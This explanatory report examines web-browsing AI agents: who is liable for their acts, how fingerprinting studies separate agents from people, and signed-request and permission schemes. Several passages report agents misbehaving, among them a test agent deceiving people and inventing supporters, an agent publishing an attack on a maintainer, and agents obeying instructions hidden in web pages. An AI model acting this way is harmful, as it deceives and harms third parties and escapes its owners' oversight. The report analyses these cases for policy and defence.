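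Telling the agent to disclose that it was an AI might have helped a little, since AISI had given it no specific instruction against deceiving people. But an agent that invents supporters can't be relied on to follow such a rule. AISI couldn't have told people itself at the time, because it didn't know the agent was contacting anyone. AISI could have blocked that contact or watched the runs as they happened, and it now plans tighter controls on Internet access and live monitoring. A duty to inform people afterwards, as AISI did, would suit a case like this better than a duty to label messages.

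Neither disclosure law would have helped the maintainer much. The agent wasn't trying to sell anything or influence a vote, so California's law wouldn't apply. Article 50 mainly governs how a provider designs its product, and the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but AISI thought it was running a simulation.

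### Responsibility when nobody ordered the act

AISI did not ask its agent to deceive anyone, and Rathbun's owner claims not to have asked for the attack. The agents' acts might still count as theirs if an agent is its user's tool, as the Ninth Circuit held in Perplexity's case. But that court was deciding who had entered Amazon's computers, and a claim for damages usually requires proof of fault as well as proof of who acted.

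To win a defamation case in the US, a private person generally has to show that whoever published a false statement was at least negligent about whether it was true. Shambaugh would have some good evidence of negligence, because the owner gave an agent a blog, told it to post often and discouraged it from asking for guidance. The owner could reply that nobody had any reason to expect an attack, and Shambaugh himself writes that this type of attack had not happened before. That would be a fair defence for the first few hours, but a much less convincing one for the days after the owner learned of the post, when the agent was still running and the post was still up. It will also be harder for the next owner to use. Some of the post may have been opinion, though, which isn't defamatory even if it is insulting.

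AISI's share of the blame is easier to judge because it published the facts. It gave capable agents access to the Internet and had no monitoring designed to watch the tests live. It admits that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. AISI can't say how far the agent recognised that the people it was dealing with were real. A court would hardly need to know, because the agent can't pay damages or be punished, and AISI's precautions can be assessed without it.

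Shambaugh argues that it matters little whether Rathbun's owner ordered the attack. If the owner did, then anyone can now use an agent to harass people easily and without being traced. If not, an agent attacked a person who stood in its way. He is right that the victim suffers the same harm and needs to find the owner either way. But it matters for what should happen to the owner, since ordering an attack is much worse than failing to supervise an agent.

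He wants rules that identify agents, make them traceable to their owners and hold those owners liable, with platforms obliged to enforce them. The strictest version would make owners pay for any harm their agents cause, whether or not the owners were careless. Victims would no longer have to argue about who wrote a line in a soul document. But that rule would be harsh on an owner whose agent obeyed instructions a stranger had planted on a web page. A negligence rule seems fairer, as long as courts treat leaving an agent unsupervised on a public site as negligent.

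Under either rule, the victim has to know whom to sue. Shambaugh was able to ask Rathbun's owner to shut the agent down only because the owner had chosen to come forward.

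## Telling agents from people by their behaviour

When visitors don't disclose whether they are agents or people, a site's operator can try to tell by fingerprinting, which means inferring what kind of software is visiting from its technical traits and behaviour. In laboratory tests, fingerprinting has separated agents from people almost perfectly, but those tests involved few people. Correctly recognising an agent also doesn't show whether it has its user's permission.

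### What a site can observe

When a customer opens a shop's website, her browser and the shop's server first agree on how to encrypt their traffic. The browser starts by listing the encryption methods it supports, in order of preference, and different software sends different lists. Each page request then carries headers, which are lines of information such as the user-agent string and the customer's preferred language.

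Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, found that four of the six agents they tested almost never stated a preferred language. In 89% of its requests, another agent, Browser Use, sent a combination of headers that no real browser would produce. But some network traits reveal more about the computer than the agent. The order of encryption methods split the six agents into two groups, probably because of differences in the computers they ran on.

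A script on a web page can read browser traits such as screen size, time zone, installed fonts and number of processor cores. It can also record key presses, clicks, scrolling and mouse movements. A person's pointer travels across the screen, but in *FP-Agent* all seven agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. People held each key for about 97 milliseconds and left about 120 milliseconds between keys. Meta's Manus held keys for 53 milliseconds and left only 1.4 milliseconds between them. Three other agents pasted their text in one go.

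Agents pause while the model chooses their next step. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) recorded visits to a test shop and found a median gap of 3.2 seconds between an agent's requests, compared with 0.6 seconds for people. They consider timing a weak sign because developers can easily change it.

The order in which a visitor reads a page can also help distinguish agents from people. An agent that works from screenshots has to scroll down to find a button, while one that reads the page's code may find it before it appears on screen. Agents may also take a different route through a site. Four of the agents Kang and colleagues tested always left out the last page they had been told to visit, perhaps because they planned their route before starting.

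### FP-Agent's seven agents and 56 students

Researchers at the University of California, Davis, built a test site with three tasks: booking a flight, putting keyboards in a shopping cart and replying to a forum discussion. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Atlas browser, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Manus, and two open-source agents, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made 1,000 runs. For comparison, 56 undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, for a total of 546 runs.

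The researchers turned each run into 418 measurements of the browser and 50 of behaviour. They used these to train a classifier with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. The classifier trained on 80% of the runs, then labelled each remaining run as the work of a person or one of the seven agents.

*FP-Agent* reports its results as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when the classifier misses members of a group or puts the wrong visitors in it. Using browser traits alone, the classifier scored only 0.82, largely because Atlas, Claude and Browser Use could look identical on the same Mac. It scored 0.999 using behaviour alone and 1 using both.

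A perfect score means that the classifier wrongly flagged no human runs, but the test included only about 109 of them. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of human runs would still have about a 4% chance of flagging none of the 109. Each student also contributed several runs, so the classifier may have trained on the typing of the same people it was tested on.

The researchers then trained the classifier on two of the tasks and tested it on the third:

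| Task missing from the training | F1 from behaviour alone | F1 from behaviour and browser traits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Forum discussion | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |

Behaviour was much less informative on an unfamiliar task. Browser traits compensated for most of the loss, but that result probably overstates how well the classifier would do on a real site. The locally run agents all ran on the researchers' own few computers, and their browser traits largely reflected those computers. The classifier may therefore have been recognising the researchers' machines, which wouldn't help a shop whose customers run Comet on their own computers.

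The researchers didn't test the classifier on an agent missing from its training data. The classifier has no label for a new agent, so it would have to classify it as one of the seven agents or as a person.

The researchers also tested the free controls that Cloudflare, an Internet infrastructure company, offers for blocking AI bots. These stopped only Manus, which identifies itself, and the other six agents completed the tasks. This result matters to small shops that rely on free controls, but the comparison favours FP-Agent because its classifier was trained on the same agents, whereas Cloudflare's controls are aimed mainly at crawlers.

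### The perfect score in *Whose Agent Are You?*

Kang and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, built a seven-page site with small obstacles. Two pages had identical sign-up forms, only one of which worked. A quiz had answer buttons whose names in the page's code didn't match the text on screen, and another page took up to three seconds to confirm a click.

The researchers tested AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI running those companies' own models. Each agent visited the site 30 times. The comparison group was 30 people. The researchers also ran three traditional crawlers 30 times each.

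For each visit, the researchers extracted nine measurements of request timing, 36 of the encrypted connection, 35 of the headers and 108 of behaviour. Their classifier, Extra Trees, combines the results of many randomised decision trees. They trained it on 29 visits from each kind of visitor, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until every visit had been tested.

Identifying visitors by their behaviour was 100% accurate, as was using all the measurements together. Request timing alone was 86% accurate, headers 82% and the encrypted connection 77%. The 100% figures exclude the crawlers, which don't run the script that records behaviour.

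The classifier wrongly flagged none of the 30 people, but that is weaker evidence than FP-Agent's 109 clean runs. Even a classifier that wrongly flagged 10% of people would have about a 4% chance of making no mistakes in 30 visits.

All 30 people also used the same laptop, which belonged to the researchers. This kept the participants' own network details out of the records, but the classifier could have learned to recognise the laptop. When the researchers removed the measurements most likely to identify a particular machine or network, the combined accuracy stayed at 100%, which suggests the laptop doesn't explain the result. The test still covers only people using the same screen and keyboard.

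The design of the site may have made it easier to tell agents from people. The measurements included which pages each visitor opened. Four of the six agents always skipped the last page, while the researchers checked that people followed the instructions. That difference alone could have separated those four agents from the people, but an online shop doesn't require customers to visit a fixed series of pages.

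Kang and colleagues didn't test the classifier on unfamiliar agents or sites, or on later versions of the same agents. In a stricter test with people, Xu and Li trained their classifiers on eight people and two shopping tasks, then tested them on four other people and a third task, rotating the tasks. All four classifiers recognised all 24 human visits, and their only errors were confusing agents with simple scripts. This supports the idea that classifiers can tell people from software, but four people are far too few to represent a shop's customers.

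A shop would also need to identify an agent before it pays. After three requests, Kang and colleagues' classifier had an F1 score only a little above 0.6. FP-Agent's classifier took about a minute to reach its best performance using all its measurements, and about three minutes using behaviour alone. Most of the agents finished their tasks within three minutes, so a shop that waited for the behavioural evidence might recognise an agent only after it had placed the order.

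### Detecting an agent and naming the product

A shop that treats all agents alike only has to detect that a visitor is an agent, but one that has an agreement with Meta and not with Perplexity also has to identify which product the agent is.

A classifier can distinguish agents from people without being able to tell which agent is which. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had almost identical connections and headers. Using either connections or headers alone, the classifier never correctly identified Google's Gemini, but it recognised people with an F1 score above 0.95. A shop that confused Gemini with Claude could still send the visitor to its page for agents.

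Sites may also be able to identify the model behind an agent, but accuracy depends heavily on the agent software. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon. They assumed that the site already knew its visitor was an agent, and tried to identify the model from its clicks, scrolling, typing and pauses. F1 scores reached 96% when every model ran in the same agent software. When the researchers trained their classifier on one agent program and tested it on another, its results fell almost to chance. Training on both programs raised F1 to between 74% and 81%.

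Their classifiers were also unreliable at detecting models they hadn't been trained on. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify in one set of tasks when it was included in the training data. Classifiers trained without it did worse than chance at recognising it as unfamiliar in three of the four sets.

Older bot detectors have only two labels, human and bot. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four such detectors without examples of agents and tested them on 1,025 agent sessions. Three of the four each labelled between 30% and 39% of the sessions human. When the researchers added a label for agents and trained the detectors on examples of them, the errors disappeared. A site with an older detector may be counting many agents as customers. The agent sessions all came from Claude working through one browser-control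 program, so the percentages may not hold for other agents.

### Why an accurate detector can be wrong about half its flags

Suppose a detector catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. How far a shop can trust its flags depends on how many of the shop's visitors are agents. These invented figures show the result for 10,000 visits:

| | 1% of visits are by agents | 20% of visits are by agents |
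|---|---|---|
| Visits by agents | 100 | 2,000 |
| Agents flagged | 95 | 1,900 |
| Visits by people | 9,900 | 8,000 |
| People wrongly flagged | 99 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are right | 49% | 96% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns. When agents are rare, the 1% of people it wrongly flags outnumber the 95% of agents it correctly flags, because there are far more people than agents. This is known as the base-rate problem.

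Most shops are probably closer to the first column. Accertify's Black Friday figure for agents' share of purchases was lower still, so this kind of detector would probably be wrong more often than right at the checkout. It would be right more often on a site that attracted many agents.

If 1% of visits are by agents, 9,900 of every 10,000 visits are by people. For 95% of its flags to be right, a detector could wrongly flag only five of those 9,900, or about 0.05%. To show convincingly that a detector is that accurate, researchers would need to test it on about 6,000 human visits without a mistake. The experiments at Davis and Amherst used about 109 and 30 human visits. Their results are consistent with a detector good enough for an ordinary shop, but also with one that wrongly flags 1% of human visits, which would be 9,900 a day on a site with a million daily visits.

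The harm from wrongly flagging a person as an agent depends on what the site does next. If a shop asks the customer to confirm her order with a code sent to her phone, she loses a few seconds. If it cancels the order, she may miss a delivery she needed, and the shop loses a sale. The harm is far greater if a freelancer loses her Upwork account, or if an honest survey panel member loses her good record because of the panel's checks. A flag that is right half the time is a reasonable basis for asking for a code, but a very poor one for closing an account.

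### What a correct flag doesn't settle

Suppose three people use Comet to buy a kettle. One has a tremor that makes it hard to use a mouse, another is busy and wants the cheapest model, and the third has stolen someone's password. Comet opens the pages and clicks the buttons for all of them, so the shop may record much the same behaviour each time. A perfect agent detector would correctly flag all three, but it wouldn't show which one the shop should stop.

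A shop might see three agents log in, two with the account holder's permission and one for a thief using a stolen password. Whether the first two also need the shop's permission depends on its terms. The thief has permission from neither the account holder nor the shop, whether he uses an agent or types the password himself. A shop that blocked every agent would turn away the two customers and still admit a thief who used the site by hand. Challenges such as CAPTCHAs do not reliably stop agents.

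Xu and Li propose a system for sites that want to admit agents but exclude simple scripts. The site scores each visitor on how likely it is to be an agent, and admits it only if the score is high enough and it also passes the site's usual access checks. A visitor can raise its score by answering a question about a long passage of text. Eight language models answered 96.5% of these questions correctly, while two simple scripts got 21% and 4% right. Xu and Li acknowledge that an agent working for a criminal could also pass.

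A visitor's actions in an account are better evidence of fraud than whether the visitor is an agent. The agent in HUMAN Security's example added 11 cards, which would be just as alarming if a person did it. A shop can limit how many cards anyone adds in an hour without working out whether the visitor is a person or an agent. The limit also wouldn't block customers who use an agent because of a disability, since they have no reason to add 11 cards.

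### People who may look like agents

*FP-Agent* recognised agents partly by missing mouse trails and text that arrived all at once. People can show the same signs. A blind customer may use a screen reader, which reads the page aloud, and move between links with the keyboard, so her pointer may never move. Someone who dictates may enter a whole sentence at once, and a password manager can fill in a form without any keystrokes.

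A detector trained only on typical users would probably flag some people who use assistive software. Neither experiment reports separate results for them, and the Davis researchers acknowledge that undergraduates are a narrow sample. Before blocking anyone, a shop would need to test its detector with people who use screen readers, dictation and other aids, and on phones, where most people don't use a mouse.

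An average error rate can hide this problem. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of visits, each customer might be flagged occasionally, or a small group might be flagged almost every time. Repeated flagging is more likely for people who use assistive software because they use the same software on every visit, so asking them to try again later wouldn't help.

An appeal would help the blind customer, but she might have to tell the kettle shop about her disability to explain why her pointer never moves. The shop could avoid this by offering every flagged customer the same simple way to confirm an order, without asking for a reason. The confirmation step would have to work with a screen reader, or she would face a second barrier.

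### What fingerprinting reveals about people

To decide whether a visitor is a person, a site has to observe people closely, and the same records can identify individuals. Kang and colleagues cite Crichton and colleagues, who studied the browsing of 150,000 users over two years. Users lost 78% to 85% of their anonymity within the first minute of a new session. When the researchers combined behaviour with browser traits, they could identify individuals among 100,000 users with an F1 score of 0.869.

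Identifying a customer from her behaviour matters less when she has signed in, because she has already told the shop who she is. It matters more on a site where she expects to be anonymous, such as a health forum, or if a company that sells detection to many sites could link her visits. The participants in both experiments had agreed to be recorded, and the researchers took steps to protect their identities, but an ordinary shopper may not know that a page is timing her keystrokes.

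Sites could limit the intrusion without giving up much accuracy. FP-Agent's measurements of typing are mostly counts and averages, such as the typical time between keystrokes, so a site has little need to keep a record of what someone typed. It could calculate these figures during the visit and delete the rest, though customers would have to trust it to do so.

Fingerprinting also puts people who use agents at risk, for example of paying more for a worse product. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that a malicious site that identified the model behind an agent could choose hidden instructions known to work on that model. It could also show that model misleading content that other visitors wouldn't see, so an outside auditor would have trouble finding the deception.

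### How quickly the results age

*FP-Agent* found that ChatGPT Agent's browser traits varied over time, probably because OpenAI was updating it. ChatGPT Agent pasted its text in that experiment, but OpenAI's agent entered text one character at a time in a later experiment by Kang and colleagues. Although the two teams may have used different versions or settings, a shop that identified agents by looking for pasted text would have missed the later agent.

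Choudhary and colleagues help to explain why this happens. Their detector relied on signs of the browser-control program, which doesn't produce the same stream of mouse and scrolling signals as a physical device. They had expected agents to be recognisable because they pause to think and then act in bursts, but the detector worked just as well without the measurements designed to capture those pauses. Lugoloobi and colleagues' results also suggest that detection depends on the software, since their classifiers failed when the agent software changed, even though the models stayed the same.

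A detector may still work after a new model is released if the agent controls the browser in the same way. An update to the control software could immediately make the detector useless, even if the customer noticed little change. Choudhary and colleagues expect their detector to fail on agents that operate a computer by other means.

New products are another problem. Neither FP-Agent nor Kang and colleagues tested Muse, the busiest agent in HUMAN Security's October count. Developers can extend classifiers like theirs with examples of a new agent, but someone has to collect those examples after every launch and major update. Xu and Li point out that companies that see traffic from many sites have an advantage here. A small shop will probably have to buy detection from one of these companies, and should ask how many real customers the detector wrongly flags and when the company last measured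 this.

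## Signed requests: letting an agent show whose it is

A developer that wants shops to recognise its agent without relying on a detector can publish a key and have the agent sign every web request, so that a shop can check which agent sent it. Web Bot Auth, the main proposal for this, makes an agent's name hard to fake. It doesn't show which customer sent the agent or what she allowed it to buy, so researchers and payment companies have proposed other credentials for that information.

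### How Web Bot Auth works

Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the method. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. Suppose an agent on its developer's servers is looking for a kettle:

1. The developer generates a pair of linked keys, which are long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures. Anyone with the public key can check those signatures but can't make new ones.
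2. The developer publishes the public key in a file, called a directory, at a standard address on its own website.
3. When the agent requests the kettle's page, its software adds three headers. One gives the address of the directory. Another lists what the signature covers, when it expires and which key made it. The third contains the signature.
4. The shop's server downloads the directory, unless it already has a recent copy.
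5. The server finds the right public key, checks the signature and makes sure that it hasn't expired.
6. The shop applies its own rules for that developer, which may mean admitting the agent, slowing it down or blocking it.

The agent uses the private key *s* to compute a signature σ = Sign(*s*, *m*), where *m* is the covered part of the request. The shop uses the public key *p* to compute Verify(*p*, *m*, σ). If anyone has changed *m*, or signed it with a different private key, the check fails.

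The shop also has to confirm that the key appears in the directory given in the request. Otherwise an attacker whose own key the shop already holds could sign with it but give the address of OpenAI's directory. The shop would find the matching key, accept the signature and record the visit as OpenAI's.

The signature doesn't have to cover the whole request:

| Part of the request | Must the signature cover it? | What covering it prevents |
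|---|---|---|
| The shop's domain name | Yes | Reusing the signature at another shop |
| The address of the developer's directory | Yes | Attributing the request to another developer |
| The creation and expiry times | Yes | Extending the signature's life |
| The page and the type of action | No, but the agent can include them | Reusing the signature elsewhere in the same shop |
| The content sent, such as an order | No, but the agent can include it | Changing the quantity or delivery address |

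Meunier and Major recommend that a signature last no more than 24 hours. Until it expires, someone who copied a signature that covered only the required parts of a request could attach it to any other request to the same shop, though they would still need the customer's login to order from her account. Signing a request's content is optional because most automated visitors only read pages, but a shop that takes orders from agents has good reason to require it.

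If a thief steals the private key, the developer can remove the matching public key from its directory. But shops may keep accepting the stolen key until their copies of the directory expire, which takes a day in Meunier and Major's example. If a shop can't reach the directory, it has no evidence either way and should treat the signature as unverified rather than false.

Signing requests is easiest when the agent runs on the developer's servers. If the developer put its private key in the browser on each customer's laptop, someone could extract the key and sign anything with it. The developer could instead sign each request on its servers and send the signature back to the laptop. Perplexity might not want to do this, because Amazon could cite the signatures as evidence that Perplexity took part in every visit.

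### Its standing and its users

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the Internet's technical standards, set up a Web Bot Auth working group in October 2025. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page, the group was due to submit its main specifications for approval in April 2026. It missed that date and adopted Meunier and Major's draft only on 1 September, according to the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) page. The draft is still a work in progress, but it builds on a general method of signing web requests that became a proposed standard in 2024.

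Some companies have begun signing or checking requests without waiting for a standard. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, and Cloudflare checks signatures for the sites that use its network. Amazon's cloud division offers agents a browser that can sign requests and offers websites a firewall that can check them, even though Amazon's own shop refuses most outside agents. The minutes in *webbotauth* (2025) list the BBC, Google and the web-hosting company Vercel among those that presented uses for the technology at an IETF meeting in July 2025, which shows interest but does not establish that they have adopted it.

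Few agents sign their requests yet. In the summer of 2026, a year after OpenAI's agent began signing, Arkose found that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions had no verified identity.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the developer's private key signed the covered parts of the request. The attackers who impersonated a popular agent to try stolen passwords could copy its user-agent string, but they could not have signed as its developer.

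The shop learns nothing from the signature about the person using the agent. The agent's requests carry equally valid signatures whether that person is an honest customer or a thief. The signature also doesn't show that the customer authorised a purchase, or that the agent is behaving well. An agent that obeyed instructions hidden in a product page would sign its requests as usual.

The shop may not know even the developer, because anyone can register a domain and publish a key there. A developer with a bad reputation can abandon one domain and start again at another. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest developers who want sites to recognise them from one visit to the next.

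A request can also carry more than one signature. Meunier and Major give the example of an agent that works through a browser run by another company, where both the agent and the browser company sign. The shop can then see that the browser company forwarded a request the agent had signed, but it can't conclude that the agent's developer authorised the browser company to act on the developer's behalf.

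The working group left most of these gaps on purpose. Its charter covers agents that act for users, but excludes identifying those users, rating bots' reputations and defining terms for what a bot intends to do. A companion draft from the IETF (2026) would let a developer publish a "Signature Agent Card" stating its agent's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests. The card would help a shop set sensible limits, but the developer writes it and could misdescribe the agent.

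### Identifying one agent and its customer

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session or one shopping trip, its own identifier. The paper compares this to identifying a particular aircraft as well as its model. The identifier would lead to information about the system, which could include its safety certifications, past incidents and whom to contact if it malfunctions.

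Such an identifier would let a shop stop one faulty agent without blocking every customer who uses the same product. It could also have helped Scott Shambaugh find someone able to shut down the agent that attacked him. But its issuer would have to know who ran the agent, and an owner who wanted to stay hidden could choose not to apply for one.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to show that an agent has a customer's permission. It builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the systems that let people sign in to one site with an account from another. The scheme uses three digital credentials. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third links them and states what the user has allowed the agent to do.

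The permission has to be precise enough for a computer to enforce. South and colleagues suggest translating the user's plain-language request into fixed rules that the user and others can inspect. "Get me a kettle for under $40" might become permission to buy one item from the kettle category, up to a total of $40. The translation can go wrong, but checking a short list of rules is easier than predicting what a language model will do.

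### A payment network's version

In October 2025, Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which it developed with Cloudflare. The protocol uses the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth, but Visa approves the agents and keeps the directory of their keys. An approved agent's signature shows the shop whether the agent is there to browse or to pay. The agent can also send payment information and details that help the shop recognise an existing customer.

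Visa's approval gives a small shop a reason to trust a developer it has never heard of. Unlike a signature from the developer alone, it also involves a company with a role in the payment.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol focuses on the customer's permission, which is given in signed records called mandates. The shop also signs the checkout it offers. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out that these records are strong evidence of what each side signed, but don't show that the basket matched what the customer had asked for. Like Visa's protocol, Google's works only with shops that have adopted it.

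### One kettle and four checks

Suppose a woman asks for an electric kettle that costs no more than $40, including delivery and tax. Her agent's app turns this into permission to buy one kettle for up to $40, leaving out the word "electric", and she approves it without noticing. The agent chooses a stovetop kettle that comes to $38 in total. In this invented case, the shop supports all four schemes:

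| Step | What the agent presents | What the shop can check | What the shop still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the product page | A Web Bot Auth signature | Which developer's key signed the request | Whether a customer or a thief sent the agent |
| Filling the basket | An identifier for this agent | Which agent it is, and whom to contact about it | Whether it will behave well this time |
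| Reaching the checkout | The woman's permission | That she allowed one kettle for up to $40 | Whether the permission matches what she asked for |
| Paying | A signature under Visa's protocol, with payment details | That Visa has approved the agent, and how to charge her | Whether she would want this kettle |

Every check succeeds, but the wrong kettle arrives. The records would still help settle who was at fault, because they show that the shop sold exactly what the permission described. The mistake happened earlier, when the app translated her request.

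The permission would have prevented a different mistake. If delivery and tax had brought the total to $43, the shop could have refused the order. A permission only to search would also have stopped Operator from buying Geoffrey Fowler's eggs, if Instacart had checked it.

A thief would also find the purchase harder to make, because the woman's shop password alone would not let him produce a permission in her name. He would also need access to the account she uses to issue permissions, so the security of that account would matter a great deal.

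Few shops, if any, could run all four checks today, because the schemes from Chan and colleagues and from South and colleagues are research proposals. Even if an agent passed every check, a shop wouldn't have to sell to it. Amazon, for example, could still refuse the agent under Amazon's terms of service.

### How shops treat agents that announce themselves

*Get In, Decide, Prove*, a benchmark published by De Valois-Franklin and colleagues in October 2026, offers some evidence of how websites treat visitors that openly identify themselves as automated. It tests whether an agent can reach a merchant's offer, whether the published terms are clear enough for the agent to decide, and what evidence of those terms would remain afterwards.

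The researchers used two declared visitors, a simple program that downloads pages and an automated browser. Both gave a name and a link to their operator in the user-agent string. Neither hid that it was automated or tried to get past a block. For a third visitor, an AI assistant operated an ordinary browser on a person's computer while the person approved each step.

On 30 September, the researchers sent the two declared visitors to the home pages of 555 merchants that two payment processors had named as clients. Each visitor could read about three-quarters of the pages. At 105 sites, or 18.9%, neither could read the page. By industry, this share was lowest for sports and venues, at 8%, and much higher in retail (29%) and travel (43%, though the sample included only 35 travel companies). At 63 sites, the server refused the request for robots.txt, the file that lists the site's rules for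 bots.

The researchers also tested four large merchants in more depth, each with one task, such as booking a hotel room within a budget. Three refused the declared visitors on their sales pages, which the ordinary browser could read. No site published enough information to confirm that its offer met the customer's conditions. At one resort, the agent couldn't work out the total price because the page didn't explain the tax, but it could still reject the offer because the cancellation rule clearly didn't meet the customer's requirement.

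The contrast between the declared visitors and the ordinary browser suggests, but doesn't establish, that sites penalize visitors for declaring what they are. In the larger test, the researchers sent no undeclared automated visitor for comparison, so some sites might have refused any program, or any visitor from the one Ontario location they used. In the smaller test, the ordinary browser differed in other ways, including having a person present. The declared visitors also didn't sign their requests, and a site that turns away an unknown name might admit one it could verify. Repeating the test with signed requests would show how much difference a signature makes.

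The benchmark's scores can also mislead, because a merchant that hides most of its site has fewer checks counted against it. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues therefore report how much of the test they could complete. If *C* is the weighted share of all checks that gave a clear result and *L* is the weighted share of all checks that the merchant passed, the score is 100*L*/*C*. The lowest possible score is 100*L*, if every missing check failed, and the highest is 100(*L* + 1 − *C*), if every one passed.

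Two of the four merchants scored 50 with a declared visitor. One had blocked so much that *C* was only 0.15, so its true score could be anywhere from 7.5 to 92.5. For the other, *C* was 0.9 and the range was 45 to 55. In a further test of 330 online stores, the researchers could rank only 115, because the rest didn't reveal enough to any declared visitor.

### When it pays to declare

Whether a developer has reason to identify its agent depends on how shops treat agents that do. A simple model makes the trade-off clearer:

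- *V* is the value of completing the task.
- *d* is the chance that the shop refuses a declared agent.
- *u* is the chance that the shop catches and refuses an undeclared agent.
- *C* is the further penalty for being caught, such as a closed account. (It has nothing to do with the *C* in the benchmark.)

A declared agent can expect to gain (1 − *d*)*V*. An undeclared one can expect (1 − *u*)*V* − *uC*, because it loses both the task and the penalty if the shop catches it. Declaring is better when (1 − *d*)*V* is greater than (1 − *u*)*V* − *uC*, which simplifies to:

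*u*(*V* + *C*) > *dV*

The figures below are invented. In each case the task is worth 10 and the shop catches 30% of undeclared agents:

| | *d* | *C* | *u*(*V* + *C*) | *dV* | Expected gain from declaring | Expected gain from hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop refuses most declared agents | 0.9 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| The shop raises the penalty | 0.9 | 30 | 12 | 9 | 1 | −2 |
| The shop admits most declared agents | 0.2 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

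Hiding is the better choice in the first case, and declaring is better in the other two. With the higher penalty, though, the shop still refuses the customer's agent nine times out of ten when it declares itself. If the shop instead admits most declared agents, the customer usually gets her kettle and the shop makes a sale.

Better detection could also change the result. If the other figures in the first row stay the same, declaring is the better choice once the shop catches more than 45% of undeclared agents. But a shop that flags visitors more readily will also flag more people by mistake, and a heavier penalty will hurt each of them more. Admitting agents that identify themselves doesn't harm people this way.

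The model treats the developer and customer as one, although their interests can differ. The developer decides whether the agent declares itself, but the shop may close the customer's account. A developer that ignores this loss will hide its agent more often than the customer would want. Shops could correct this by penalizing developers they can identify, and developers could let customers choose whether their agent declares itself.

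Perplexity's refusal to announce its agent fits the first row. Amazon had said it could use the identification to block the Assistant, which put *d* close to 1. eBay's ban on agents without express permission has much the same effect. A signature alone wouldn't change either company's policy and might make a refusal more certain. It lowers *d* only at shops that would admit agents but worry about impostors.

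The 29% of retail home pages that neither declared visitor could read gives a very rough idea of *d* for an unknown agent without a signature. The chance of refusal at a checkout could be much higher or lower. The study had no undeclared visitor for comparison, so it offers no estimate of *u*.

### Anonymity

Meunier and Major acknowledge that signing makes an agent less anonymous, and say their protocol is the wrong choice for an agent that doesn't want to identify itself. To protect users, they advise developers to use a key that identifies a company, role or product rather than an individual. If a million people use the same agent, its signature reveals almost nothing about any one of them.

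That answer is much less help to someone who runs her own agent. If nobody else uses her key, every site she visits can recognise her by it, and sites that share records can link her visits. She could publish new keys at a new address, but she would lose any trust she had built up at the old one.

Credentials can also describe the customer. Bandara and colleagues want agents to declare the person they represent and their intent in every request, and Pattison and colleagues also want them to identify whoever authorised them. At a checkout this reveals little extra about the customer, because the shop needs her name and address to deliver her order, but on a health forum it could expose something she had good reason to keep private. Sites should therefore ask whom an agent represents only when it signs in or buys something, and leave public pages open to agents that don't say.

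Some people may also worry that sites will treat unsigned requests as suspicious. Meunier and Major say that a missing signature is no evidence about the sender, who may well be a person, but they let each site decide how to handle unsigned requests. A site under pressure from bots could still demand a signature from any visitor it suspects.

### The firms that keep the lists

Web Bot Auth lets a developer publish a key without asking anyone or joining a central list. But a valid signature from an unknown developer gives a shop no reason to trust that developer. A small shop won't investigate hundreds of developers, so it will probably rely on a list from a company such as Cloudflare or Visa. That company could then decide which agents thousands of shops admit.

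Nottingham's *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (2026) reports the fear that every bot might eventually have to authenticate itself, which would make new bots harder to introduce and push some markets towards centralisation. The bot-protection business already seems fairly concentrated. In de Valois-Franklin and colleagues' study, 119 sites challenged or refused at least one declared visitor, and 61 of those sites used the same bot-management service.

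Nottingham also explains how authentication could help small developers. Sites now judge bots largely by IP address, so a developer that rents its servers loses its reputation when it changes address, and can be penalized for what someone else did from the same address. If it signs requests with a key, it keeps its reputation wherever its agent runs. This helps small developers that sites already know, but not newcomers.

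The working group's charter requires it to consider the effects on the openness of the web and to avoid bottlenecks. However, the charter excludes rating the reputation of bots, and a list of trusted agents is such a rating. The companies that keep the lists would therefore have to provide safeguards themselves, or regulators would have to require them. Published admission criteria and a quick appeal process would be a good start, especially where a company that keeps a list also sells its own agent.

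### Blocking competitors

A reliable name makes it easier to refuse one particular agent. A shop could block Perplexity's Assistant and admit every other agent, without the risk of turning away customers by mistake. It could also discriminate less visibly, by showing a competitor's agent worse offers than everyone else sees. Nottingham says some sites already hide commercially sensitive information, such as prices, from bots.

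Defenders of a site's right to choose can reply that sites already block agents, but crudely. Blocking an IP address can shut out other people who share it, and they may never learn why. Nottingham adds that some bots are more powerful than the sites they visit. A small shop facing Muse may need a precise way to refuse it. This argument is much weaker for Amazon, which has its own shopping assistant to protect.

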